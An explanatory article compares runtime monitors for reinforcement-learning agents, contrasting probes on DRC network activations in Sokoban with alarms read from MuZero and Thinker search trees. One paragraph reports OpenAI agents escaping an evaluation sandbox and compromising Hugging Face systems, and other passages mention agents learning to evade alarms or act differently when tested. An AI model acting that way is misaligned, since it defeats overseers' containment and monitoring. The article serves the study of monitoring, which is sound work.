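# Monitoring AI agents at run time: probes on activations versus the outputs of an explicit planner

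## What is being compared, and why watch an agent while it runs?

Runtime monitoring of an AI agent means watching the agent while it works, so that a person or another program can step in before it does damage. An agent here is a program that acts repeatedly in some environment (a game, a warehouse, a computer network) and whose later choices depend on the results of earlier ones. At each step the monitor takes a signal from the agent, turns it into a score for how likely trouble is, and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The agent may then halt, a person may take a look, or a safer action may replace the one the agent was about to take.

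A monitor can read either an agent's activations or the outputs of its planner. Many agents are neural networks that turn what they observe straight into an action, with no visible plan in between. An engineer can monitor such a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Other agents contain a planner, which simulates what different actions would lead to before each move and uses the results to choose one. A monitor can read these simulated futures directly. The choice affects how people build agents, because an engineer can attach a probe to an existing network, but a planner has to be part of the design.

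### Reinforcement learning, and a game with no way back

Much of the research on this question comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training an agent by trial and reward. At each time step t the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. One complete run is an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: formally, a function π(s, a) that gives the probability of action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with distant ones counting for less:

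Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its policy. Many agents learn to estimate value alongside the policy, and a sudden fall in that estimate is one of the simplest possible warning signals, but it is crude. A low estimate means that little reward is expected, without indicating why, and it doesn't account for any harm that the designers left out of the reward.

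The running example will be Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game about a warehouse keeper. In the version that *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) uses, the agent moves a character around a small walled grid and has to get four boxes onto four marked squares. The character can push a box but cannot pull one. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, because the character would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. Unless that corner is a target, the level can no longer be completed. A box against a straight wall with no target along it also makes the level impossible, but because the box still slides, a human beginner may not notice for another twenty moves.

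Mistakes in Sokoban harm no one, but the game suits a study of warnings because its mistakes are irreversible and a short program can check whether one has occurred. Chung and colleagues also wanted a game with many levels, so that they could test their predictors on unseen ones, and with more than one way to solve each level, so that the agent's next moves would not be obvious from the board.

Their paper also gives an exact form to what a monitor tries to estimate. Let g equal 1 whenever the event of interest happens (a box enters a corner, say) and 0 otherwise. The monitor looks L steps ahead and estimates

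P(g = 1 at some step from t+1 to t+L, given Sₜ and Aₜ)

where Sₜ and Aₜ are the current state and action. Even somebody who holds the agent's complete policy cannot simply read this probability off. The policy gives the agent's action in a given state, and nobody yet knows which states will come. Any further information that narrows down the future is therefore welcome, and both activations and plans are candidates.

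### Three kinds of agent

Chung and colleagues sort agents into three classes, following an earlier survey of the field. Explicit planning agents use a simulator or a world model, which is a learned approximation of the environment that predicts the results of actions. MuZero is the standard example. Before every move, it uses its world model to search through many rollouts (simulated sequences of actions and their predicted consequences), then takes the action the search visited most often.

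Implicit planning agents have no world model or search procedure, yet they behave as if they plan. The example here is Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that carries a memory from one move to the next and passes its internal state through the same layers several times before each move. Arthur Guez and co-workers designed it and trained it on Sokoban and other puzzles. It solved more puzzles when they allowed it extra computation, as a planner would, and they argued that it had learned to plan without a built-in planner.

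Non-planning agents have neither the machinery for planning nor the behaviour, and they typically do badly at puzzles that call for foresight. Chung and colleagues used IMPALA for this class. IMPALA is strictly an actor-critic training method, in which one output of the network proposes actions and another estimates value. DRC learns by a method of the same family, but the IMPALA agent in these experiments used a network with no memory and no repeated passes. DRC is therefore less clearly distinct from IMPALA than either is from MuZero. Anyone can check whether MuZero plans by reading its code, but the claim that DRC plans is an empirical one about a trained network and is open to dispute.

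Each class of agent gives a monitor different information. Chung and colleagues expected an explicit planner's plan to be the most informative, because a person can usually interpret it. An implicit planner's plan, if it has one, is somewhere in its activations. A non-planning agent's activations may contain only a compact description of the present state, in which case the monitor has to predict the future itself.

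### Why testing before release is not enough

Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour in an agent before its release often succeed, but they can also miss serious failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, makes this point with the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for several months, and users got round its precautions within a day of the launch. The paper also discusses a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene. The car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only under the conditions of the test. If other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the figure may no longer hold. A system might also behave well in a test because it has picked up on signs that it is being tested.

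Monitoring an agent at run time is easier than testing it beforehand, because a monitor has to cover only the present situation, not every situation the agent could meet. It can also use information that no tester had, namely the actual state and what the agent is computing in it. In their sketch of a self-driving system, Dalrymple and colleagues include monitors that check whether the assumptions of the system's world model still hold, and that trigger a backup action ahead of time if they do not. But developers have to build a monitor and set its threshold using past data, so it too can fail on roads unlike those in the data.

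In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI staff had investigated an alert in late June and advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning and actions rather than their activations, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

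### Build the plan in, or read the network afterwards

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning and a founder of the company AMI Labs, holds that safety should come from an agent's architecture. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His proposed agent has a perception module that encodes the present state, a world model that predicts the next one, and two sorts of cost. The task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs, which nothing in the agent can alter, apply to every predicted state on the way. Written out, the agent searches for the sequence of n actions that makes

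task(sₙ) + guard(s₁) + guard(s₂) + … + guard(sₙ)

as small as possible, where the world model computes each state s from the previous state and the action. In Sokoban a guardrail could attach an enormous cost to any predicted state with a box in a hopeless corner, and the search would then discard every sequence that leads there. In a later lecture LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, set such planners against agents that map a state directly to an action. He put today's language-model agents among the latter, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions".

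Dalrymple and colleagues want something stricter, a quantitative guarantee. Their scheme has a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that certifies that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. They ask that relevant parts of the world model "be auditable or monitorable at run time", because its assumptions may hold only part of the time. Their verifier is separate from the agent, whereas LeCun puts the check inside the planner, as a cost that the planner minimises. They explicitly allow the agent at the core to stay uninterpretable, but they want people to be able to inspect the world model that the verifier uses to check the agent's outputs. That model need not be the agent's own. A newer proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), brings the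 two closer together by having agents learn world models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis.

Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, think a developer can train whatever network performs best and work out afterwards what its activations represent. This approach requires no change to the design and applies to the opaque systems that people already use. DRC is strong evidence for their view. If a network without an explicit planner has learned to plan, then its activations contain a plan that researchers could find, and LeCun's division of agents into planners and mere reactors leaves out networks that learn to plan. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They name mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a network into components that a person can understand, as a possible route to stronger safety bounds than testing alone can give,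 but they warn that it is difficult to extract the "beliefs" of a black-box model reliably.

The two approaches are similar in practice because an explicit planner's predictions may not be readable either. LeCun wants world models to predict in an "abstract representation space" rather than generate video or simulate the world in detail, so the forecast of a box in a corner would be a list of numbers, not a picture. Somebody must then construct a guardrail cost that recognises the corner in those numbers, which is much the same job as training a probe. The forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that explicit planning would make interpretability much easier, provided that people can understand the world model's hidden states.

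A readable prediction may also be false. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for a policy that is provably safe for n steps according to a world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, one should believe the policy safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one per cent, this lower bound is about 95% over five steps and about 61% over fifty. LeCun uses the same expression to argue that language models accumulate errors as they generate text, but the argument applies equally to long simulated futures. A planner that searches again after every move can correct itself using what it now observes. A warning about something fifty moves away cannot be corrected this way, because it has to come before those observations. Even accurate predictions would not guarantee safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a literature review, lists errors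 in observation, in the evaluation of outcomes and in the execution of actions among the other ways a planning system can come to act unsafely.

### What a good warning needs

An accurate warning distinguishes between an agent that will push a box into a corner in three moves, leaving it stuck, and an agent that will walk up to the same box and turn aside. The warning must also come early enough to act on. An alarm at the moment of the push may be soon enough for an automatic block, but a person needs longer to react, and one move later the box is already stuck. False alarms must also be rare, since most moves in most episodes are harmless. Chung and colleagues mention the risk that operators shut down an agent that was not going to do anything wrong, and operators who have done so a few times may well begin to ignore the monitor.

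Lastly, the warning should be hard to silence. If developers train an agent not to set off alarms, it may learn to push the box without setting one off. An attacker who finds out which signal the monitor reads can also try to keep that signal looking normal.

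## How does a probe read a plan out of a network that was never given a planner?

DRC, the Sokoban network without a built-in planner, computes thousands of numbers before each move. If it has a plan, those numbers encode it, but they aren't labeled. A probe is the standard tool for finding out what information they contain.

### Fitting a probe

To build a probe, an engineer runs the agent for many episodes and saves its activations at every step. She then labels each step with the property she wants to predict. If the property lies in the future, she adds the labels after the episode ends. For example, if a box went into a corner at move 30, she can label moves 20 to 29 with a 1, for "a box enters a corner within the next ten moves", and the earlier moves with a 0.

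Next she fits the probe, which computes a score

s = w · z + b

where z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To work out w · z, one multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The agent's own weights stay as they were. If the property has several possible values, the probe has a separate w for each and predicts whichever value scores highest. The engineer then tests the probe on episodes that she did not use for fitting, since a probe with enough weights can simply memorise its examples.

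A probe can score well on the test even if the network has predicted nothing, because much of what a competent player will do can be predicted from the board. If a box stands next to an empty target with nothing in the way, the player will probably push it there. The activations also contain a description of the board, so the probe might compute the obvious push from that description. To check for this, the engineer fits a second probe to the network's raw observation, using the same labels. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network has probably done part of the predicting. If the two do about equally well, the activations may hold no plan, and the engineer could get about as good a warning from the observation alone.

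Even if a probe predicts the future clearly better from the activations than from the observation, this shows only that the activations contain information about the future. To find out whether the network uses that information to choose its moves, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the agent behaves differently. Only a test on the harmful event itself can show whether a monitor can rely on the information.

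### A map of arrows

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed a DRC agent that solves 97.3% of levels it has not met before. Their network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. One such run is a tick. Each layer keeps a memory in the shape of the board, an 8 × 8 grid with 32 numbers at every position. Given that shape, the researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and they gave every square two labels:

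- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it will not do so again in the episode.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The probe for a square received only the 32 numbers at that position. It had no constant b and 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible values, which is far too few to memorise the roughly 107,000 moves in the fitting data. Bush and colleagues tested it on 1,000 further episodes in other levels.

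Most squares carry the label "never", so a probe can have high accuracy even if it rarely identifies the other labels correctly. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For the value "left", precision is the share of squares predicted to be "left" that really are, and recall is the share of true "left" squares that the probe identifies. The researchers computed F1 for each of the five values and took the unweighted average, called the macro F1. For the agent's approach direction, the probe on the raw board predicts "never" almost everywhere, so its F1 is 0.90 on "never" and zero on "up", "down" and "left".

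*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language summary of the work, reports that probes on the activations reach a macro F1 above 0.8 for the agent's approach direction and above 0.86 for box pushes at every layer. Probes on the observation reach only about 0.2 and 0.25. The activation probes perform best on box pushes at the middle layer, where precision averages about 92% across the four directions, so roughly one in twelve of the pushes the probe predicts is wrong.

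This comparison slightly favors the activation probes. An observation probe on one square gets only the contents of that square, such as a wall or a box, while the network's activations at that position also carry information from elsewhere on the board. Bush and colleagues also fitted probes to 3 × 3 patches. Averaged over the five values, their observation probes rise to about 0.46 for the agent and 0.52 for boxes, and their best activation probes to about 0.90 and 0.95. The gap is still wide, but all of these baselines are linear, and predicting what a Sokoban player will do from the board is not a linear problem. A second neural network trained on the board alone might close more of the gap.

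The researchers also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead. Each probe received a layer's entire state, 2,048 numbers, and so had 64 times as many weights as a single-square probe. These probes did only slightly better than the corresponding probes given the raw board. The network therefore doesn't seem to hold a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right", at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. It holds something more like a map with arrows, and when arrows lead away from several boxes, the map doesn't show which box the agent will push first.

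This is a limitation for a monitor. An arrow into a corner means the agent is going to push a box there before the episode ends, but that could be in two moves or in forty.

### How the plan forms and changes

When Bush and colleagues applied the single-square probes to all 64 squares at once, the arrows tended to join up into routes from boxes to targets. Each probe takes input only from its own square, so the coherence between neighbouring arrows has to come from the network.

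The routes grow from tick to tick. Some extend forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two meet, and several can grow at once. Routes can also change. In one level, the first decoded plan routes a box down a short corridor, where it would block the agent's way to another box and target. Within a few ticks, the arrows switch to a longer route that leaves the corridor free. In other levels, the plan at first assigns two boxes to the same target, then redirects one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall, opening a shortcut, the plan sometimes changed to use it and sometimes stayed the same.

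These examples were chosen, so they may not be typical. Bush and colleagues also ran a more systematic test over 1,000 episodes. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation, and applied the probes after each tick. They then compared every decoded plan with what the agent went on to do. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks at all three layers. This rise is better evidence of planning than the high scores themselves, because nothing on the board moves during those five steps, and a probe that merely recovered the board from the activations would not be expected to improve.

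A related test used levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. The tempting move, pushing the near box straight onto the near target, blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any idle steps when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three idle steps to solve that share when it was 14 squares long. In the paper's illustrated long-corridor examples, the decoded plan at first includes that push. During the idle steps, a route forms backward from the far end, and once it reaches the entrance, the plan changes to move the near box out of the way.

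A monitor reading the plan before that change would have raised an alarm. The alarm would have been right if the agent had to move at once, but wrong if it had time to keep computing. The same probe decodes both final plans and drafts that the agent may still revise.

### Changing the plan to see whether the agent follows

None of this yet rules out that the arrows are a by-product, something the network computes and then ignores. To test whether the network uses them, Bush and colleagues changed them. The weights w that a probe has for the value "left" can also serve as a tool for editing. Adding them to the activations g at a square,

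g′ = g + w

pushes the network towards representing that square as "left". The researchers built 200 levels (25 designs in eight orientations) in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which it can push one box to a target by a short route or a long one. Left alone, the agent goes the short way. They added the "never" weights along the short way and an arrow at the start of the long way, and counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long way.

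At the final layer, this worked in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. The box result was much weaker at the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random vectors. In other levels, which the agent never solves without idle steps, adding suitable arrows could make it succeed straight away. So the network acts on the information the probes find, though this is clearer at some layers than at others.

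The best layer for reading a plan may not be the best one for changing it. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per move. Probes for box pushes were somewhat more accurate at its eighth layer than at its sixth, but editing the sixth changed the agent's behaviour far more often. They found the same mismatch in a 24-block ResNet, a common type of network without memory. Edits to its first block worked very well, although probes were more accurate at later blocks. A developer who picks the layer with the highest probe score may therefore be reading a copy of the plan that the network has already acted on.

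### Reading the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a network constructs its plan. In 2024, members of the same group had fitted probes for future moves to a DRC network and found that the agent often pauses for a few steps before acting and that its decoded plan changes faster while it waits. One of their probes, with only 135 weights, predicted the next action with 77.9% accuracy. In the newer paper, Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the 2024 network, which is not the one Bush and colleagues trained, and found that they could do without probes.

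Each layer holds 32 numbers at every position on the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all positions. The three layers have 96 channels in total, and Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all by hand. Twenty channels have high values on squares from which the agent will later push a box, with each channel covering one direction. Ten do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves about ten to fifty ahead, so the network keeps a coarse record of when things will happen, even if it has no list of actions.

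To test whether the agent depends on these channels, the researchers wiped each channel's stored value at every step and let the network recompute it from the current observation alone, so the channels could no longer carry a plan from one move to the next. Wiping the 59 path channels cut the share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

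They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the equivalent edits with probes. For the agent channels, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also puts weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's own steps support this. For boxes, the gap is only about four percentage points and the margins of error overlap, so "not causal" seems too strong for a probe whose edits work more than 80% of the time.

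The paper's main advance is its account of how the arrows spread. A network of this type updates each square from the 3 × 3 patch around it, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. The network first activates path channels next to boxes and targets. Plan extension kernels then copy the activation from square to square. For example, in a channel for pushing right, one such kernel passes activation from a square to its right-hand neighbour, where a box would be after the push. The kernels thus contain a piece of a world model, although nobody explicitly trained the network to learn one. Other kernels pass activation backward from the targets, and a weaker set lets a route turn a corner.

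Walls produce negative values. The same kernels carry these values back along the planned route and erase it, so another can replace it. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasure by making the negative values positive. In one level, the planned route then went through a wall. Across a sample from 512 levels, the change prevented erasure 85.1% of the time in the long-range channels but only 48.9% in the short-range ones, where negative values also have other functions.

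They found the same structures in four more networks that they trained from different random starting points. For these networks, they labeled channels with an automatic rule instead of by hand. The rule gave a channel a label if its AUROC for some future movement was over 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On the original network, the rule agreed only moderately with the hand labels (an F1 of 0.74 for the box and agent channels).

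The explanation is incomplete, as the paper acknowledges. Twenty-one channels still have no label. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first, and the explanation doesn't predict when it will switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle can also change which plan wins, for no apparent reason. Both unexplained behaviors matter for a monitor because the order of the pushes determines how much time is left before a harmful one. The study also covered only DRC networks playing Sokoban, where the memory has the same layout as the board. A plan may be much harder to find in a network whose activations don't match the layout of its environment.

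### From a decoded plan to an alarm

Neither group tested a monitor, though one would be easy to build from their results. A short program could list the corners that are not targets and raise an alarm whenever a decoded arrow shows a box being pushed into one. The program would need a rule that such a push is bad, because the arrows contain only a direction. Neither paper reports what share of these alarms would be correct.

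At its best layer, the box probe of Bush and colleagues wrongly draws an arrow on about 0.6% of the squares that no box will leave. About 59 of the 64 squares are of this kind at a typical moment, so the probe draws roughly one stray arrow for every three board positions. Few of these will point into a corner, but genuine pushes into a corner are also rare, because the agent solves nearly all its levels, and the fitting data will contain few examples of them. The published scores, which average over all squares and moments, are therefore a poor guide to how the probe performs on the few where a box might be pushed into a corner.

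The plan a probe reads can be a good warning even if it has no influence on the agent, provided it correlates with the behaviour, as a falling barometer does with storms. But that correlation may break when conditions change. Evidence that the network uses the plan gives more reason to expect the correlation to last, though the agent may still revise its plan after the alarm.

A probe also detects only what someone chose to label. The box label that Bush and colleagues chose records only the next push off each square. If two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, the label omits the second push, so a probe trained on it can't detect that push. But Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's channels one by one and found the second push represented in the long-range channels well before the first took place.

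## What does an explicit planner show, and how is an alarm read from it?

Researchers had to find the arrows in a DRC network before they could read them, but an explicit planner stores its simulated futures in a data structure that programmers designed. A monitor can therefore look up which actions the agent tried in simulation, how often it tried each one and how good the results seemed. Because of how the search fills in these entries, they are not forecasts of what the agent will do, even though some look like forecasts.

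### One decision, step by step

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) built MuZero from three networks. The representation network turns the latest observations into a latent state z, a list of numbers that stands for the current position. The dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network takes a latent state and returns a value estimate v and a policy prior π(a|z), which gives each action a probability before any search.

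Before each move, MuZero uses these networks to build a search tree. The root is the latent state of the current position, each branch is an action, and each further node is the latent state that the dynamics network predicts after that action. The tree grows one simulation at a time. A simulation starts at the root and, at every node it passes, takes the action with the highest score on this formula, given here in the notation of He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*:

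Q(z, a) + c · π(a|z) · √ΣN / (1 + N)

N is the number of earlier simulations that took action a from this node, and ΣN is the total for all actions there. Q is the average predicted return from those simulations of a, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The factor c is about 1.25 and hardly changes over a few hundred simulations. The first term favours actions with high predicted returns in earlier simulations. The second favours actions with a high probability under the policy prior, and it shrinks as an action is visited more often, so that the search also tries other actions.

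Sooner or later, a simulation takes an action that no earlier one has taken from that node. The dynamics network then computes the reward and the new latent state, the prediction network evaluates that state, and the search adds it to the tree. The simulation ends there, l actions from the root. Its estimate of the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹rₗ + γˡv

where each r is a predicted reward and v is the value estimate for the new node. In the step called backup, the search averages G into the Q of the first action, does the same with the corresponding sums for the later actions on the path, and adds one to each N. Because Q is an average, a single bad discovery barely moves it. If 61 simulations through an action average 0.71 and the next one returns 0.10, Q falls only to 0.70.

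Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed MuZero 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. After these simulations, MuZero chooses its action by visit count N, not by Q. The probability of each action is proportional to N^(1/T), where a lower "temperature" T favours the most-visited action more strongly. After the move, MuZero observes what happened and searches again.

### What a monitor can read

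The preferred rollout is the most useful planner output for a monitor. To extract it, a program starts at the root of the search tree and follows the most-visited action at each node until the tree ends. This gives a sequence of actions, predicted rewards and latent states. When Chung and colleagues studied MuZero, they gave their predictor only this rollout, because a tree search usually produces too many rollouts to use them all. The agent may not follow the whole rollout, since its next search may lead to different actions. Later steps are also based on fewer simulations, because the visits at each node are divided among the actions that follow. The first step may be based on dozens of simulations and the last on only one.

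The root value is the search's estimate of the return from the current position. A monitor has to read it on the original scale, because MuZero rescales Q using the lowest and highest values in the current tree. The best action anywhere in the tree therefore scores 1 even if every action in it has a poor expected return.

A monitor can also read the visit distribution, which shows how the search divided its simulations among the possible next moves, and the predicted rewards, which show when the world model predicts that a box will reach a target. The rollouts need careful reading because MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, so a rollout can include an illegal move further on. A rollout can also continue past the end of the game.

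None of these entries describes a box in a corner. If the tree contains that information at all, it is in the latent states.

### A worked tree

Suppose MuZero runs 100 simulations in a Sokoban level. Of these, 62 begin with "push left", 30 with "push up" and 8 with "wait". Suppose also that somebody has found a way to recognise a stuck box in a latent state, and that 50 of the 62 "push left" simulations pass through a state with a box stuck in a corner. (Chung and colleagues also allowed 100 simulations per move in Sokoban, but they counted every node the search passes through as one, so their trees held fewer rollouts than this one.)

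An agent that takes the most-visited action will push left. A monitor could compute two fractions as a warning:

50/100 = 0.50

50/62 ≈ 0.81

The first fraction is the share of all simulations that ran into a stuck box. The second is the share among simulations that begin with the agent's next move, which seems more relevant. Neither is a probability of harm, because visit counts record how the search divided its simulations among moves. It would therefore be wrong to report the second fraction as an 81% risk.

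MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, so it predicts one outcome for each action. The branches of the tree are therefore alternative choices, not chance events with known odds. After pushing left, the agent searches again from the new position and makes one more move, rather than picking one of the 62 simulations at random and carrying it out.

How the search divides its effort depends heavily on the policy prior. Suppose the prior is 0.5 for "push left", 0.3 for "push up" and 0.2 for "wait", and the three Q values are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.52. For "push left", the selection formula then gives

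0.70 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 10/63 ≈ 0.80

and it gives about 0.80 for the other two as well. The rule tends to even out these scores, so counts of 62, 30 and 8 are what one would expect when two moves look almost equally good and the prior leans towards one of them. If the two pushes exchanged priors and the Q values stayed the same, the counts would settle at about 39, 53 and 8, and the agent would push up. If pushing up keeps every box out of the corners, the danger is then gone. But if the same proportion of "push left" simulations still ran into a stuck box, the first fraction would be about 0.31.

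The 50 simulations also aren't 50 separate pieces of evidence, because a simulation that enters a node already in the tree reuses the stored state. If all 50 pass through the same node, the dynamics network predicted the stuck box only once. With good value estimates, the search would give a hopeless position a low value and soon explore other moves. A high visit count therefore suggests that the value network has missed the problem, or that the alternatives look even worse. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't mean the risk is 81%. Conversely, a few visits to the corner may mean that the search examined the mistake and rejected it.

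The location of the 50 simulations in the tree also matters. The preferred rollout leads into the corner if they share one path, but it may avoid the corner if they are scattered over several branches while the 12 safe ones stay together.

The only fraction in this tree that is a real probability is 62/100, the chance that the MuZero agent chooses "push left" when T = 1. With T = 0.25, which Schrittwieser and colleagues used late in training on Atari, the chance is about 95%. Chung and colleagues always took the agent's most probable action.

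To turn the 0.81 into a probability of harm, an engineer has to calibrate it as she would a probe's score. She records the fraction over many decisions, notes how often a box actually got stuck afterwards, and fits a curve that converts the fraction into a probability. Chung and colleagues went further and trained a neural network to predict events from the whole rollout. A monitor that reads a plan may therefore need labelled episodes, as a probe does.

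### Planners that show more, and less

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, runs much the same search but uses a simulator with the true rules of the game. Every node holds an exact position, and the search considers only legal moves and stops where the game ends. In an AlphaZero-style agent for Sokoban, a short program could check any node for a stuck box and would always be right about what the moves leading there would do. The only uncertainty would be which moves the agent would choose. But this requires a perfect simulator, which engineers rarely have outside games.

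MuZero does without the simulator, but its predicted states are no longer readable. It is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies accurately, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Seeing what such a state contains requires a decoder, a network that turns it back into an image. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained decoders together with MuZero on five games. The decoders did little harm to performance. Agents with them were slightly stronger at Go and Gomoku, and scored sometimes higher and sometimes lower in the three Atari games than agents without them. The decoders drew the stones on a Go board accurately in positions like those from late in training. In Breakout, where the player hits a ball with a paddle, they left out the ball, even when decoding the current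 screen, before the dynamics network had predicted anything.

MuZero searches by a fixed formula, whereas the agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns how to search. Before each real move, the agent makes 19 imaginary ones. Each time, it picks an action and a world model predicts the result. The agent also chooses whether to continue from the predicted state or reset to the real one, but the algorithm forces a reset once a simulation is five steps deep. The agent receives a summary of the search tree in fewer than 100 numbers, including visit counts and the mean and highest returns of its rollouts. Only the real moves earn reward, so the agent learns to simulate whatever helps it choose them well.

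A Thinker agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the world model, but it took about seven days to train instead of one. The world model predicts images, so people can watch the rollouts. In one example from the paper, the agent tries four rollouts, pushing different boxes towards targets, and then follows the third for its next five moves.

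Thinker's rollouts are hard for a monitor to interpret because a neural network, rather than a fixed formula, chooses the move. The network seems to take both visit counts and returns into account. Chung and colleagues gave their predictor all of Thinker's rollouts in the later comparison because one generally can't tell in advance which of them the agent will act on. The trained agent also learned to reset when a simulated state is irreversible, so a rollout that ends with a box in a corner, followed by a reset, is probably a plan that the agent has dropped. An alarm that responds to a stuck box in any rollout would go off even for these dropped plans.

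Model-predictive control, a standard method in robotics, works much like the planner LeCun proposes. The robot carries out the beginning of the lowest-cost plan, then the program plans again. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) points out that in classical control, a designer specifies the state variables, such as positions and velocities. The plan is then a trajectory in physical units, so an engineer can test in one line of code whether a robot arm will come within five centimetres of a wall. But model-predictive control doesn't guarantee a readable plan. PlaNet, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as the basis for a family of agents called Dreamer, also plans this way, but with a learned latent model, so its trajectory is a sequence of latent states.

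The Dreamer agents have a world model but make no plan when they act. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, in which an "actor" network learns from simulated sequences up to 16 steps long. In the real environment, the world model still encodes what the agent observes, but the actor chooses each action "without lookahead planning". A monitor could run the actor forward in the world model to produce a forecast, but the agent would not have used that forecast to choose its action. Dreamer's predictions are fairly easy to inspect, since the model can generate 45 frames of video from five frames and a list of actions. MuZero does plan, but nobody can directly read the states that make up its plan.

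### From a plan to an alarm

To specify an alarm on a plan, an engineer writes a predicate g(s, a), which equals 1 for the harmful event. The simplest alarm applies it to the preferred rollout and goes off if

g(ŝₖ, âₖ) = 1 for some k from 1 to L

where ŝₖ and âₖ are the predicted state and planned action k steps ahead. If the predicted states are readable, the engineer needs no examples of stuck boxes to build this alarm. She writes down what a stuck box is, and she can change the definition later without training anything. This is a considerable advantage over a probe when the harm is rare.

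She must also decide which rollouts to test. If she tests only the preferred one, she'll miss a mistake that the agent switches to after its next search. If she tests every simulation, she'll get alarms about moves that the search tried once and abandoned. As a compromise, she can require the corner to appear in the preferred rollout of two consecutive searches, which gives the agent a chance to revise its plan but delays the warning by one move.

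With latent states, a program has to learn the predicate. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier ℓ on a world model's latent states and counts a state z as a failure when ℓ(z) < 0. Like a probe, this classifier needs labelled examples, but unlike the probes on DRC, it can also classify states that the model predicts for later steps. *AnySafe* (2025) lets users specify the harm while the system is running, by supplying an image of what to avoid. Its training treats images from the world model's data as possible constraints, so the system learns to handle many of them. Both systems also override the agent's actions, but an engineer could use the detection step alone as an alarm.

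### Harms that the world model leaves out

A predicate can only detect what the predicted states contain. In their experiment, Chung and colleagues painted one empty tile in each Sokoban level blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The blue tile has no effect on the reward, so a world model that learns only what matters for reward need not represent it. They therefore added a training loss that penalises any difference between the predicted image and the real one. This loss didn't harm the agents' play, and it didn't depend on which event the monitor would look for.

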